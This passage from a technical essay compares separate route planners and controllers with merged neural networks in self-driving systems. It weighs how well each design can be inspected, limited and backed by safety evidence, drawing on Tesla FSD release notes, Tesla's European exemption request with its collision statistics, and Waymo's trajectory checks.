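### Separate parts or one network

When the route planner, driving planner and controller are separate, an engineer can read the command, the waypoints and the steering angle after a crash, and can replace one component without retraining the others. However, information is lost between components. A choice among six navigation commands carries at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, which is too little to express "the exit is probably closed, but check". A list of waypoints doesn't show the controller that the network came close to outputting a stop. The teams building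 the components can also hold different assumptions for years without noticing, as long as the components happen to work together.

Merging the parts and training them as one removes the fixed message between them, so they can no longer disagree about its format or meaning. It also removes the place where an engineer could inspect the message or enforce a limit on it. If a merged network takes a wrong exit, the developers can change its inputs and watch what happens, but they may not be able to tell whether it misread the route or the road.

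A network whose parts are trained together can still output detected objects and forecasts that people can read, as UniAD does. But UniAD's plans made little use of those outputs, so accurate detections alone would have been weak evidence that its plans were safe.

Tesla has moved from separate parts toward a merged design in its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires an attentive human driver. The notes for version 13, in Tessie's *Version 2025.14.9* (2025), list a "redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking", half the delay between camera and control, and upgrades to every part of the network. The software also began routing cars around road closures detected by others in the fleet. This gave the route planner feedback from the road, which many research systems lack, though a car still had to detect a closure before others could avoid it.

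According to release notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year*, Tesla added "navigation and routing into the vision-based neural network" in version 14 to handle blocked roads and detours in real time. A car can then respond to a closure it detects without waiting for a new route. The notes also describe the car choosing forks to follow the navigation route, so some route guidance apparently still comes from outside the network. They do not specify whether the network or the outside route has priority when the two disagree, which a safety case would have to establish.

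Tesla's *Article 39* asks European regulators for exemptions from the UN's driver-assistance rules. Tesla argues that its network plans by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which does not fit rules written for deterministic software. That is a fair description of the network, but its output could still be subject to fixed limits. For example, Tesla asks to exceed a limit on sideways acceleration that a separate layer could enforce, as in the example contract. Its evidence is that the system reaches 3 m/s² or more 55–75% less often than people driving Teslas with active safety features. This supports the claim that the system usually drives gently, but it is statistical evidence offered in place of a limit that code could guarantee.

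The case rests mainly on the performance of the car as a whole:

- In North America, major collisions per mile were 40–69% lower than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road.
- In eight European countries, Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with no collision that Tesla attributed to the system.
- On fixed routes in six European cities, Tesla ran over 230,000 tests at features such as traffic lights and roundabouts, with no safety-critical event.

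These results include mismatches between components that separate tests would miss. By the formula above, 793,000 miles without a collision support a collision rate below about one per 264,000 miles for a car with an engineer ready to take over. The fixed-route tests provide less evidence than their number suggests, because repeated passes through the same roundabout are not independent. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

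Tesla argues that judging the system by its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent its safety, which also depends on driver monitoring and on the driver taking over. That is reasonable for a supervised system, but the collision rates then measure the network and the driver together, so they cannot show how the network would do without the driver. A planner's benchmark score has the same problem, because the controller's own steering can raise it.

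Change control is the weaker side of the case. Version 14 came out after September 2025, and by Tesla's mileage figures, at least 85% of that year's 1.9 billion North American miles on the current hardware were driven before October. Any collision rate for the whole of 2025 therefore mostly reflects the earlier design, which kept routing outside the network. That rate is useful evidence about version 14 only if Tesla can show that the change did not make driving worse, for instance by comparing the two versions on the same roads.

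Waymo has kept an explicit onboard layer that checks every trajectory, which lets Waymo enforce hard limits. A log of the plans this layer rejects could serve as evidence in a safety case, though Waymo's posts about the layer give no figures on rejected plans.

The two designs also differ in what an operator can do in an emergency. With a separate route planner, an operator can keep cars off a road by changing their routes, as Waymo did with freeways. If the network chooses the detours, removing a road from the route planner's map no longer guarantees that the car will stay off it. The developers would need a separate check that the planned path stays on permitted roads. That check needs a map and an accurate position, so the map supplier remains part of the safety case even when the network does the routing.
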